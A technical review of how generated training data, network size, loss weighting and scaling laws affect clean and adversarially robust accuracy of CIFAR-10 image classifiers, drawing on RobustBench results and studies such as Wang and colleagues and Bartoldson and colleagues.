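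Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the given label, which limits the damage from wrong labels. With a million EDM images, it raised clean accuracy by 0.72 points and robust accuracy by 0.52. The choice of attack version probably matters little, since the 2021 team tried both and saw no significant difference. That team also trained each network twice and kept the better one, which slightly favours the older result.

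The gap in clean accuracy is 5.5 points against the DDPM network trained without CutMix. On EDM images, CutMix changed clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points and lowered robust accuracy by half a point. Four stronger augmentation methods did not improve robustness either. Wang and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in implementation. Another possible explanation is that the EDM images already have the variety that CutMix adds to lower-quality images.

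Subtracting Wang and colleagues' estimates for labels (1.4 points) and label smoothing (0.7) from the 5.5 points leaves about 3.4 for better images and everything else. This figure is rough because the effects may not be additive. The sampler experiment suggests that the factors other than image quality are not negligible. The newer recipe reached 86.97% clean accuracy, a point above the DDPM run without CutMix, even though it used half as many epochs and unconditional images with a far worse FID (10.06, against 3.28 for DDPM).

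Wang and colleagues also list 88.10% clean and 61.51% robust accuracy for a network trained with the loss in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, using a million DDPM images, batches of 512 and 400 epochs. With the same number of images, batch size and epochs, their EDM network is 3.0 points more accurate on clean images and 1.8 points more robust. The loss differs here too, so neither comparison isolates the generator, but both imply that most of the jump in clean accuracy came from the images and their labels.

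### What the generator knows beyond its images

Diffusion models may be useful in training for more than generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* follows Wang and colleagues' recipe and adds one term to the loss. For each training image, the frozen EDM processes a slightly noisy copy, while the classifier processes the attacked version. The added term is lower when the classifier's features, after passing through a small trained layer, point in a similar direction to the EDM's internal features.

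| Network and generated images | Clean, without → with the extra term | Robust, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, none | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| WRN-28-10, 1 million, 400 epochs | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
| WRN-28-10, 20 million, 2,400 epochs | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |

With a million generated images, the extra term raised clean accuracy more than doubling the number of epochs, which gave 91.43%. Without generated images, the term added 4.6 points, about as much as 100,000 to 200,000 generated images added in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The two sets of runs used different networks, however. The term's gain shrinks as the number of generated images grows, so the features and the images seem to provide some of the same information.

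EDM apparently helps because it learned to generate images. When the researchers replaced it with a network of the same design trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy with a million images fell to 62.62%, below the result without any extra term.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* also suggests that image quality may not be the main reason generated images help, partly because earlier work had found them easier to classify than photographs. It doesn't test this idea directly. The experiment with sampling steps supports it only for images that are already good, since improving the FID from 35 to 2.5 made a large difference.

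### Choosing which images to keep

The usual confidence filter removes bad images and wrong labels, but it also removes unusual images. Recent studies choose images in quite different ways.

Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, select images in nearly the opposite way to the usual filter. They argue that a network of limited size should use its capacity on images close to its decision boundary, because attacks are most likely to succeed there. Their simplest method keeps the images on which the classifier is least confident. Their best method uses k-means to cluster images by the classifier's internal features and selects from the regions where the classifier is most uncertain. It also keeps some images from far inside each class so that the network does not overfit to the boundary.

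This selection gave almost the same robust accuracy with a fifth to a tenth as many extra images. On SVHN, a tenth of the DDPM images did about as well as all of them. Total training time was between a quarter and a third of that with the full pool, because the network converged sooner. Ghosh and colleagues also fine-tuned a DDPM to produce boundary images directly, which avoids generating millions of images and discarding most of them.

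How impressive a tenfold reduction is depends on the size of the original pool. In Wang and colleagues' sweep, training on 500,000 images without boundary selection gave clean accuracy within 0.4 points of the 5 million result and robust accuracy within 1.3. Cutting the pool from 1 million to 100,000 lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points and robust accuracy by 4.5. Selection helps most in that lower range, where limited resources keep a trainer from using enough images. The method aims to match the full pool with fewer images, so it is not evidence that better selection would raise the best achievable accuracy.

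A study of ordinary training suggests that the ceiling could depend on which images the generator makes. In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) divided the real images of each class into two groups. The first contains every image that is the nearest neighbour of some other image in the class, and these tend to be typical examples; the second contains the rest. Generated images resembled the first group more than the second on every dataset they measured, and classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 made more mistakes on the second group.

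Liu and colleagues then scored each generated image on its similarity to real images and on how far it departs from the typical ones, and kept the highest scorers for each group. With this selection, classifiers needed up to 40% fewer generated images to match the accuracy of training on real data. None of these classifiers was trained adversarially. But if generators do favour typical images, a filter that keeps only the most confidently classified ones would make the bias worse. A network with 92% clean accuracy is likely to make many of its remaining mistakes on rare-looking test images.

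## What does RobustBench show when data and network size are separated?

With the same training images, moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 raised clean accuracy by about one point and robust accuracy by about three. Adding generated images raised the clean accuracy of either network by up to eight points. Most of the clean accuracy recovered since 2020 therefore came from data, although the exact split between data and network size depends on which results are included.

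The leaderboard's overall trend can't separate the effect of generated data from that of network size. *VanillaBench* reports that the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 84.56% in 2020 to 93.16% in 2023. The 2023 average covers only four models, all trained on 10 to 50 million generated images, and two of them have the 70-16 dimensions. The 2020 models used no generated images and were mostly smaller. In 2024 the average fell to 91.42%, largely because three of that year's ten models are listed with no generated images and have clean accuracy of about 86%.

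### Same images, larger network

A fairer comparison uses pairs of networks from the same paper that were trained on the same kind and number of images. RobustBench lists four such pairs. The two EDM pairs come from Wang and colleagues, whose paper also reports some runs that the leaderboard leaves out.

| Added images | WRN-28-10, clean / robust | WRN-70-16, clean / robust | Clean gain | Robust gain |
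|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 web photographs (2020) | 89.48% / 62.76% | 91.10% / 65.87% | +1.62 | +3.11 |
| 1 million DDPM, CutMix (2021) | 87.33% / 60.73% | 88.54% / 64.20% | +1.21 | +3.47 |
| 100 million DDPM (2021) | 87.50% / 63.38% | 88.74% / 66.10% | +1.24 | +2.72 |
| 1 million synthetic, newer loss (2022) | 88.61% / 61.04% | 89.01% / 63.35% | +0.40 | +2.31 |
| 1 million EDM (2023) | 91.12% / 63.35% | 91.98% / 65.54% | +0.86 | +2.19 |
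| 50 million EDM (2023) | 92.27% / 67.17% | 93.25% / 70.69% | +0.98 | +3.52 |

The larger network has more than seven times as many parameters, so each doubling in size added roughly 0.4 points of clean accuracy and one point of robust accuracy.

The pair with 1 million EDM images is the closest match, since both networks trained for 400 epochs with batches of 512. In the 50-million pair, the WRN-28-10 trained for 1,600 epochs with batches of 2,048 and the WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs with batches of 1,024. These differences probably matter little for clean accuracy, because the smaller network's clean accuracy was no higher after 2,000 epochs than after 1,600 when it trained on 20 million images.

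Wang and colleagues also trained both networks for 800 epochs on 5 million EDM images. The WRN-28-10 reached 91.87% clean and 65.53% robust accuracy, and the WRN-70-16 reached 92.58% and 67.92%. The larger network's lead in robust accuracy was 2.19 points with 1 million images, 2.39 with 5 million and 3.52 with 50 million, while its lead in clean accuracy stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 points. Larger networks seem to gain more robustness than smaller ones from extra images and training time, but not more clean accuracy.

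Larger networks also take more compute to train. Wang and colleagues needed 9.93 minutes per epoch on eight A100 graphics cards for the WRN-70-16, and 3.45 minutes on four cards for the WRN-28-10. At those speeds, training with 50 million generated images took about 110 card-days for the larger network and 15 for the smaller one. Generating the images would take about 18 card-days at the speed they reported, and others can reuse the images.

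### Smaller and larger networks

The leaderboard also lists two networks trained on DDPM images: a PreActResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, and a WRN-106-16, which should have a little over 400 million.

| Network | 1 million DDPM, clean / robust | 100 million DDPM, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% / 56.66% | 87.35% / 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 87.33% / 60.73% | 87.50% / 63.38% |
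| WRN-70-16 | 88.54% / 64.20% | 88.74% / 66.10% |
| WRN-106-16 | 88.50% / 64.58% | |

With 1 million images, the WRN-28-10 appears to be 3.8 points more accurate on clean images than the PreActResNet-18. Part of that gap comes from CutMix, which Croce and colleagues' model list includes in the names of the three wide networks but not the PreActResNet-18. The WRN-28-10 trained on the same images without CutMix had 85.97% clean accuracy, 2.4 points above the PreActResNet-18. With 100 million images, the gap in clean accuracy was only 0.15 points, but the PreActResNet-18 was still 4.9 points less robust.

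*Helper-based Adversarial Training* (2021) uses a different method and gets similar results with 1 million generated images. Its PreActResNet-18 reaches 86.86% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy, and its WRN-28-10 reaches 88.16% and 60.97%. This PreActResNet-18 is 3.3 points more accurate on clean images than the one in the table and slightly more robust. Changing the method therefore raised the small network's clean accuracy more than tripling its size did, which added 1.3 points.

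At the large end of the size range, WRN-106-16 has about 50% more parameters than WRN-70-16. Its clean accuracy was 0.04 points lower and its robust accuracy 0.38 points higher, so with a million DDPM images the extra parameters brought almost no gain.

Parameter count is a poor guide to accuracy when the training data also differ. A WRN-82-8 on the leaderboard, with roughly 80 million parameters, trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 has more than three times as many parameters and trained on 50 million images. Its clean accuracy is 0.14 points higher, but its robust accuracy is 0.9 points lower.

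### Dividing the gain between data and size

The best 2020 network trained only on CIFAR-10 and Wang and colleagues' best network are both WRN-70-16s, so all of the later network's 7.96-point gain in clean accuracy came from something other than size. To estimate the effect of size too, we need networks of both sizes, each trained with and without generated images. Of the four results below, the WRN-70-16 without added images comes from Gowal and colleagues, and the other three come from Wang and colleagues.

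| Clean / robust | No added images | 50 million EDM images | Gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 84.55% / 54.37% | 92.27% / 67.17% | +7.72 / +12.80 |
| WRN-70-16 | 85.29% / 57.14% | 93.25% / 70.69% | +7.96 / +13.55 |
| Gain from size | +0.74 / +2.77 | +0.98 / +3.52 | |

From the small network without images to the large one with them, clean accuracy rises by 8.70 points. If we add the images first, they account for 7.72 points and the larger network for the other 0.98. If we enlarge the network first, size accounts for 0.74 points and the images for 7.96. Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average them:

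$$\text{data} = \frac{7.72 + 7.96}{2} = 7.84, \qquad \text{size} = \frac{0.98 + 0.74}{2} = 0.86.$$

This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. By this measure, data account for 90% of the clean gain. For robust accuracy, the same calculation attributes about 13.2 of the 16.3 points to data and about 3.1, or 19%, to size. Size contributed more to robustness than to clean accuracy, both in points and as a share of the gain.

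### How much the split depends on the cells

The WRN-70-16 without added images is the least comparable cell, because it came from a different team three years earlier. Gowal and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs, while Wang and colleagues trained their small network for 400, with a different learning-rate schedule and label smoothing. A later WRN-70-16, from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, reached 86.02% clean accuracy without added images. If we use that figure, the clean gain from size rises from 0.86 to 1.2 points and the gain from data falls to 7.5 points.

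Augmentation can distort the split in the same way. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* reports 60.07% robust accuracy using CutMix and weight averaging without generated images, 2.93 points above the 57.14% in the grid. If that score is for a WRN-70-16, as seems likely, using it would increase the robust gain from size to 4.6 points and reduce the gain from data to 11.7. But the increase would come from CutMix, which the small network in the grid did not use, rather than from size.

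The effect labeled "data" also includes other differences between the columns. The networks with 50 million generated images trained for four to ten times as many epochs as those without generated images. If they are replaced with the two networks that trained on 1 million images for 400 epochs, data accounts for 6.63 points and size for 0.80. So about 1.2 of the 7.84 points attributed to data came from the larger pool, longer training and bigger batches together. Giving the networks without generated images the same long schedule wouldn't be a fair comparison, because longer training made them worse.

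Chance is a bigger concern for the effect of size than for the effect of data. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across Wang and colleagues' repeated runs, so the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.2. A clean gain of 0.86 or 0.98 points from size is therefore unlikely to be luck. Size seems to add 0.24 points more with extra images than without, but that figure combines four runs and is well within chance.

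Runs without added images are noisier. The ±1.20-point spread in clean accuracy that Gowal and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 alone shrank to ±0.25 with web photographs. Early stopping is a likely reason, since without extra data the best epoch comes just before a steep decline. The 0.74 points that size adds without images could therefore be chance, although weight averaging may have made those two runs steadier. Other comparisons without added images are just as scattered:

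- Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 has 0.35 points less clean accuracy than their own WRN-34-20.
- In the *LAS-AT* (2022) entries, a WRN-70-16 beats a WRN-34-10 by 0.68 points.
- In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, a WRN-70-16 beats a WRN-28-10 by 1.70 points.

The largest source of variation is the choice of images. The next table repeats the averaging for other grids. In the three middle rows, all four networks come from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. In the last row, they come from Wang and colleagues, and the starting point is a WRN-28-10 already trained with a million EDM images.

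| Change in data | Clean gain from data | Clean gain from size | Size's share of clean gain | Size's share of robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to 50 million EDM | 7.84 | 0.86 | 10% | 19% |
| None to 500,000 web photographs | 4.80 | 1.40 | 23% | 24% |
| None to 100 million DDPM | 2.95 | 1.47 | 33% | 23% |
| None to 1 million DDPM | 1.29 | 1.34 | 51% | 31% |
| 1 million to 50 million EDM | 1.21 | 0.92 | 43% | 39% |

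A larger network adds 0.9 to 1.5 points of clean accuracy in every row, but its share of the combined gain ranges from a tenth to a half because the gain from data varies so much. With a million DDPM images and no CutMix, a larger network helped clean accuracy as much as the images did. The 90% figure for data therefore applies to EDM images with a long training run. It also depends on the starting point, since someone who already has a million good images can expect similar clean gains from a larger network and from more images with longer training.

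Results are similar on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training photographs but 100 classes. Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 68.06% clean accuracy with a million EDM images, and their WRN-70-16 reached 75.22% with 50 million. Averaging over the two orders of making these changes attributes about 4.8 points of the gain to the extra images and training time and 2.4 to network size. Both factors matter more than on CIFAR-10, presumably because CIFAR-100 has only 500 photographs per class.

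### What the leaderboard leaves out

Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench to identify the most successful ideas in robust training, so any attribution based on it reflects the methods that worked best. The 2021 entries with generated images all used DDPM, although the same researchers had tried other generators that helped much less. A "gain from data" calculated from these entries is therefore the gain from the best images anyone had found. Picking a generator at random would have helped less on average.

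The comparison may instead understate the effect of size. Wang and colleagues tuned $\beta$, label smoothing and the mix of real and generated images on WRN-28-10s, then used much the same settings for the WRN-70-16, which might have done better with its own tuning. Gowal and colleagues kept the better of two networks for each setting, which slightly biases their scores upward at both sizes.

### Trading one accuracy for the other

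A more serious problem with counting points of clean accuracy is that a trainer can gain them just by lowering $\beta$. Wang and colleagues measured this effect on a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with a million EDM images.

| $\beta$ | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46% | 62.32% |
| 3 | 91.83% | 63.03% |
| 4 | 91.30% | 63.11% |
| 5 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 6 | 90.77% | 63.23% |
| 7 | 90.39% | 63.29% |
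| 8 | 90.25% | 63.19% |

Wang and colleagues chose $\beta = 5$ because it gave the highest robust accuracy. However, robust accuracy differs by only 0.32 points between $\beta = 3$ and $\beta = 8$, while clean accuracy differs by 1.58. Raising $\beta$ above 5 lowers clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy. By contrast, in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 experiment on a small network without added images, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 6 points.

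Lowering $\beta$ from 5 to 3 raises the WRN-28-10's clean accuracy by 0.71 points and lowers its robust accuracy by 0.32 points. That is most of the 0.86-point gain in clean accuracy from switching to a WRN-70-16, without the extra computation. With the same images and epochs, the WRN-70-16 has 91.98% clean and 65.54% robust accuracy, compared with 91.83% and 63.03% for the WRN-28-10 at $\beta = 3$. At similar clean accuracy, the larger network is therefore about 2.5 points more robust, and a trainer could exchange some of that robustness for clean accuracy.

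More data raised both clean and robust accuracy by a lot, so the gain is clearly not movement along the trade-off. The same test works for longer training and a larger pool of images. At $\beta = 2$, the WRN-28-10 in the table has 92.46% clean accuracy and 62.32% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained on 20 million images for 2,400 epochs, has almost the same clean accuracy (92.44%), but its robust accuracy is 67.31%, about 5 points higher.

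Some leaderboard entries differ mostly in how they trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Like Wang and colleagues' entry, the entry for *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) is a WRN-28-10 with 20 million synthetic images, but it has 0.28 points less clean accuracy and 0.42 points more robust accuracy. Which network is better depends on what the user needs.

Two other entries have practically the same clean accuracy and very different robustness:

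| Entry | Network | Synthetic images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics* (2023) | WRN-28-10 | 10 million | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| The leaderboard's top entry (2024) | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Both entries lose 1.1 points of clean accuracy compared with the 94.78% standard model, yet the top entry classifies almost 1,000 more of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. The networks differ in size, number of training images and training method, so we can't tell from this pair which of these made the difference. But in both cases the loss of clean accuracy is small, even though their levels of robustness are quite different.

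The higher clean accuracy of the 2023 network in that pair probably reflects a trade-off with robustness. Its clean accuracy is 1.25 points higher than that of Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 with 20 million images, but its robust accuracy is 3.42 points lower. In the $\beta$ sweep, a gain of 1.34 points in clean accuracy lowered robustness by only 1.03 points. If the same trade-off held for the longer run, Wang and colleagues could have matched the 2023 network's clean accuracy and kept more robustness, but they did not report that experiment.

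Because the leaderboard ranks models by robust accuracy, researchers have a reason to choose $\beta$ as Wang and colleagues did. Many entries could probably have gained half a point or more of clean accuracy by giving up very little robustness. The losses in clean accuracy on the leaderboard are therefore somewhat larger than they need to be.

### Gains that disappear under a stronger attack

MeanSparse, a 2024 method, seemed to offer robustness without more data or a larger network. After a network has finished adversarial training, MeanSparse adds an operation that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, so an attacker's small changes to those values have no effect. Adding it to the top entry's WRN-94-16 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.08 points.

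However, such an operation also hides information from gradient-based attacks, because its output doesn't respond to small changes. A stronger attack, BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), runs the network normally but substitutes a smoother operation when calculating the gradient. Combined with the APGD attacks from AutoAttack, it gave lower scores for all three of these MeanSparse models. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate table for that dataset.

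| Base network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWRN-70-16, a modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each case the network with MeanSparse ended up less robust than the one without it. *VanillaBench* uses AutoAttack scores, so it names the 75.28% model the most robust on CIFAR-10, whereas RobustBench ranks by the best known score and puts that model second. The networks in the two-by-two grid do not use MeanSparse. Where the leaderboard lists both their AutoAttack and best known scores, the two differ by at most a few hundredths of a point.

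### Entries since April 2026

The leaderboard seems to have stopped growing. It listed 98 robust models for this setting in April 2026. Croce and colleagues' model list had the same top entries in May, and *VanillaBench* again counted 98 models in July and dated the most recent to 2024. Newer results exist elsewhere. For example, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports a WRN-28-10 with higher clean and robust accuracy than Wang and colleagues' entry.

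## Do controlled experiments on network size and data size agree?

They mostly agree. In experiments that deliberately vary network size or the number of images, a larger network adds more robust accuracy than clean accuracy, as in the leaderboard pairs. The most thorough study also found that the number of training images should grow about as fast as the network. Dividing a fixed amount of computation differently between network size and training images makes little difference to clean accuracy, but changing the type of network and lowering $\beta$ can raise it noticeably.

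### Size alone

Mądry and colleagues explained why robust networks might need more parameters. A straight line may separate two classes of points, but a robust classifier has to keep the square of allowed perturbations around each point on the correct side, which can require a much more complicated boundary. To test this, they repeatedly doubled the size of a small MNIST network and, on CIFAR-10, compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. Some small networks that could be accurate with ordinary training assigned every image the same class after adversarial training. As networks grew, their loss under attack fell.

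The wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Both networks had the same design, so extra width alone did not remove the 7.9-point gap.

One early study, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), found that widening a network with four convolutional layers helped against gradient-based attacks but not against the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for adversarial examples differently. The lack of improvement against CW probably doesn't carry over to large adversarially trained networks, since Mądry and colleagues' wide network had 46.8% accuracy against PGD with the CW loss, about the same as its 45.8% against their hardest ordinary PGD attack.

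Gowal and colleagues varied depth and width separately. Their WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 networks each have roughly 146 million parameters and took about five hours to train. The deeper network, WRN-46-15, was 0.96 points more robust without web photographs and 0.66 points more robust with them. Robustness therefore depends on more than parameter count, even when the data are the same.

In those sweeps, clean accuracy rose as networks grew, although their full recipe did not always show this. On SVHN, without extra data, moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-34-20, which has five times as many parameters, only raised clean accuracy from 92.87% to 93.13% and robust accuracy from 56.83% to 58.02%.

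Width may help less than depth because wider networks are less stable. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, separated clean accuracy from stability, which is how often an attack leaves a prediction unchanged. At the same $\beta$ (they write $\lambda$), wider networks were more accurate on clean images but less stable, and could end up less robust. Based on a theoretical analysis, they attribute the lower stability to the fact that wider networks' outputs tend to be able to change faster when the input changes slightly. They recommend raising $\beta$ as the network gets wider.

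This complicates any comparison of two network sizes at the same $\beta$, including the pairs from Wang and colleagues. Some of the larger network's extra clean accuracy may come from weaker effective regularisation. Raising $\beta$ to compensate would probably shift the larger network's gain from clean accuracy towards robustness.

### Varying size, number and quality together

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran the largest controlled experiment, reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained eight WideResNets, from a WRN-28-4 with 6 million parameters to a WRN-82-16 with 316 million.

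The experiments used seven sets of generated images. Five came from EDM, using 5 to 20 sampling steps, and had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.82. The other two came from newer generators and had FIDs of 1.76 and 1.65. Each network trained on 5 to 100 million images from one set, or at most 30 million for three of the sets.

The newer experiment used Wang and colleagues' training recipe, with TRADES at $\beta = 5$, but no CIFAR-10 photographs. Apart from rare repeats, a network saw each generated image only once, so the number of images also set the length of training, with 100 million images equal to 2,000 epochs of 50,000. Wang and colleagues had varied the number of images and the length of training separately and found that, beyond about a million images, longer training mattered more than a larger pool. The newer experiment can't separate the two effects, so "more data" in its results means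 more images processed.

Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula to the test loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\gamma}} + E'$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The term with $N$ is the part of the loss that a larger network would remove, and the term with $D$ is the part that more images would remove. $E'$ is a floor that neither can lower. Image quality changes two of the constants:

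$$B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta} \qquad E' = E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon}$$

The fit gave $A = 6.69$, $B = 9.89$, $E = 0.48$, $\alpha = 0.24$, $\gamma = 0.23$, $\epsilon = 0.16$ and $\zeta = -0.28$. (Bartoldson and colleagues call the second exponent $\beta$, like the TRADES weight.) Worse images raise the floor, because $\epsilon$ is positive, and reduce the benefit of adding images, because $\zeta$ is negative. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are small, so doubling the network or the number of images removes only about 15% of the corresponding term.

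Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 runs on the best image set and the quality terms to three other sets. The formula predicted the losses well on two further sets. They left out small networks trained on many good images because these did worse than the formula predicts, but including them changed the constants only slightly.

Putting Wang and colleagues' experiments into the formula gives a separate test. Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust accuracy is close to $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, where $L$ is the loss, so we can convert a difference in loss into a difference in accuracy.

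| Change, from Wang and colleagues' experiments | Robust gain from the formula | Robust gain measured | Clean gain measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 400 to 2,400 epochs | 3.9 | 3.62 | 1.31 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, 400 epochs | 2.9 | 2.19 | 0.86 |
| Better images, FID 2.48 to 1.82 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The formula slightly overestimates each gain but gets their order and rough size right. That is good agreement given that the two groups used images differently. Wang and colleagues mixed in photographs and reused generated images many times in some runs.

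### How to spend a training budget

A larger network also makes each training image more expensive. Bartoldson and colleagues measured the cost in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, and found that

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D$$

was accurate to within 1% across their runs. The constant is large for two reasons. A convolutional network applies the same weight at many positions in an image, so even one pass through the network takes many operations per parameter. Adversarial training also needs the equivalent of about 27 such passes for each image, compared with 3 for ordinary training. The ten-step attack takes 21 of them and the TRADES update the other 6.

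With the budget fixed, a larger $N$ means a smaller $D$. The predicted loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\gamma B'}{D^{\gamma}},$$

that is, when a small percentage increase in either one would reduce the loss equally. It follows that the best $N$ grows as the budget to the power $\gamma/(\alpha+\gamma)$, and the best $D$ as the budget to the power $\alpha/(\alpha+\gamma)$. Bartoldson and colleagues report these exponents as 0.48 and 0.52. With ten times the computation, a trainer should therefore use a network about 3.0 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images.

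The balance shifts toward network size when the images are poor. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the exponents more simply, from the best run at each level of computation. The exponents for network size and data size were 0.73 and 0.27 with the worst images, and 0.56 and 0.43 with one of the best sets. This fits Gowal and colleagues' finding that larger networks can make up for poor images.

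Wang and colleagues' best network had 267 million parameters and processed 100 million images, counting repeats, which cost

$$7822 \times (2.67 \times 10^{8}) \times 10^{8} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOPs.}$$

A WRN-82-8 has 79 million parameters, so the same budget allows about 340 million images. The table also includes a WRN-82-12, which fits this budget too, and Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run. The formula gives the network and image terms, with an FID of 1.65 in every row.

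| Network | Parameters | Images processed | FLOPs | Network term | Image term | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, Wang and colleagues | 267 million | 100 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.064 | 0.109 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-12 | 178 million | 150 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.070 | 0.099 | 93.04% | 71.41% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | about 340 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.085 | 0.082 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
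| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 0.059 | 0.075 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In Wang and colleagues' run, the image term is much larger than the network term, so the network was too big for the number of images. The two terms are almost equal for the WRN-82-8, which helps explain why this much smaller network was more robust. It also needs less than a third of the compute to run after training. Some of the gain in robustness may come from the images, because Bartoldson and colleagues used better generators and up to 300 million distinct images, six times as many as Wang and colleagues.

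Clean accuracy differs by only 0.21 points among the three networks with the same compute budget, about what chance alone would produce between two runs. If anything, the largest network is slightly ahead. Moving computation from the network to the images therefore improved robustness without recovering any clean accuracy.

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, using a network half the size the formula recommends increases the training computation needed for the same loss by only about 10%. It also halves the computation needed to classify each image.

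Training the WRN-94-16 took almost seven times as much computation as Wang and colleagues' run. It processed 500 million generated images, drawn from 300 million distinct ones, and its batches included one photograph for every seven generated images. Its robust accuracy was 3.02 points higher than Wang and colleagues' network, but its clean accuracy was only 0.43 points higher. The photographs may not have mattered much, because Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network on 300 million generated images and no photographs, and it reached 93.27% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy.

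*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, a smaller 2023 study by Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, also examined how adversarial training scales, but its predictions do not account for image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a conclusion similar to its title.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula predicts $L$, the TRADES loss at $\beta = 5$, not clean accuracy. A network can lower this loss by becoming more stable without classifying any more clean images correctly. The exponents of 0.48 and 0.52 therefore give the best split for reducing a mixture of the two errors, weighted heavily towards robustness. The best split for clean accuracy alone could be different.

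Results on clean accuracy have to come from the trained networks. In the three comparisons from Wang and colleagues, clean accuracy rose by roughly a third as much as robust accuracy. Between their best network and the WRN-94-16, it rose by only a seventh as much. Clean accuracy seems to level off before robust accuracy, at least for WideResNets trained at $\beta = 5$. Fitting clean accuracy at several values of $\beta$ would test this properly, but Bartoldson and colleagues didn't do this.

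### A ceiling near 90%

With an unlimited network and unlimited images, only the floor $E'$ remains. For perfect images, with an FID of zero, the floor is 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of

$$1.2575 - 0.7496 \times 0.48 \approx 90\%.$$

The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 84% for images with an FID of 1.65, the best that Bartoldson and colleagues had, and about 76% for an FID of 6.79. Approaching these ceilings would take an enormous amount of compute. For one of their best image sets, the predicted loss at $10^{25}$ FLOPs, 7,000 times the compute used for the WRN-94-16, corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 80%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, even with perfect images, would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

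The 90% figure is much less certain than the comparisons between trained networks, because the floor of 0.48 is far outside the range of the experiments. The formula gives a loss of about 0.70 for the WRN-94-16. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complicated formula, in which poor image quality limits the benefit of adding more images. Its floor for perfect images is 0.52, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 87%. Both fits assume a WideResNet and the same TRADES loss, so a different network or training method could have a different floor.

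### When people are fooled too

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer matched their labels, so they collected the 2,629 test images that their WRN-94-16 misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked images without a time limit and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. They then did the same with the original images. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

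The three people were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals. If they had classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%. GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, typically because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of the wrong class. In the others, the original object was too hard to make out. Removing the invalid images raises the WRN-94-16's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

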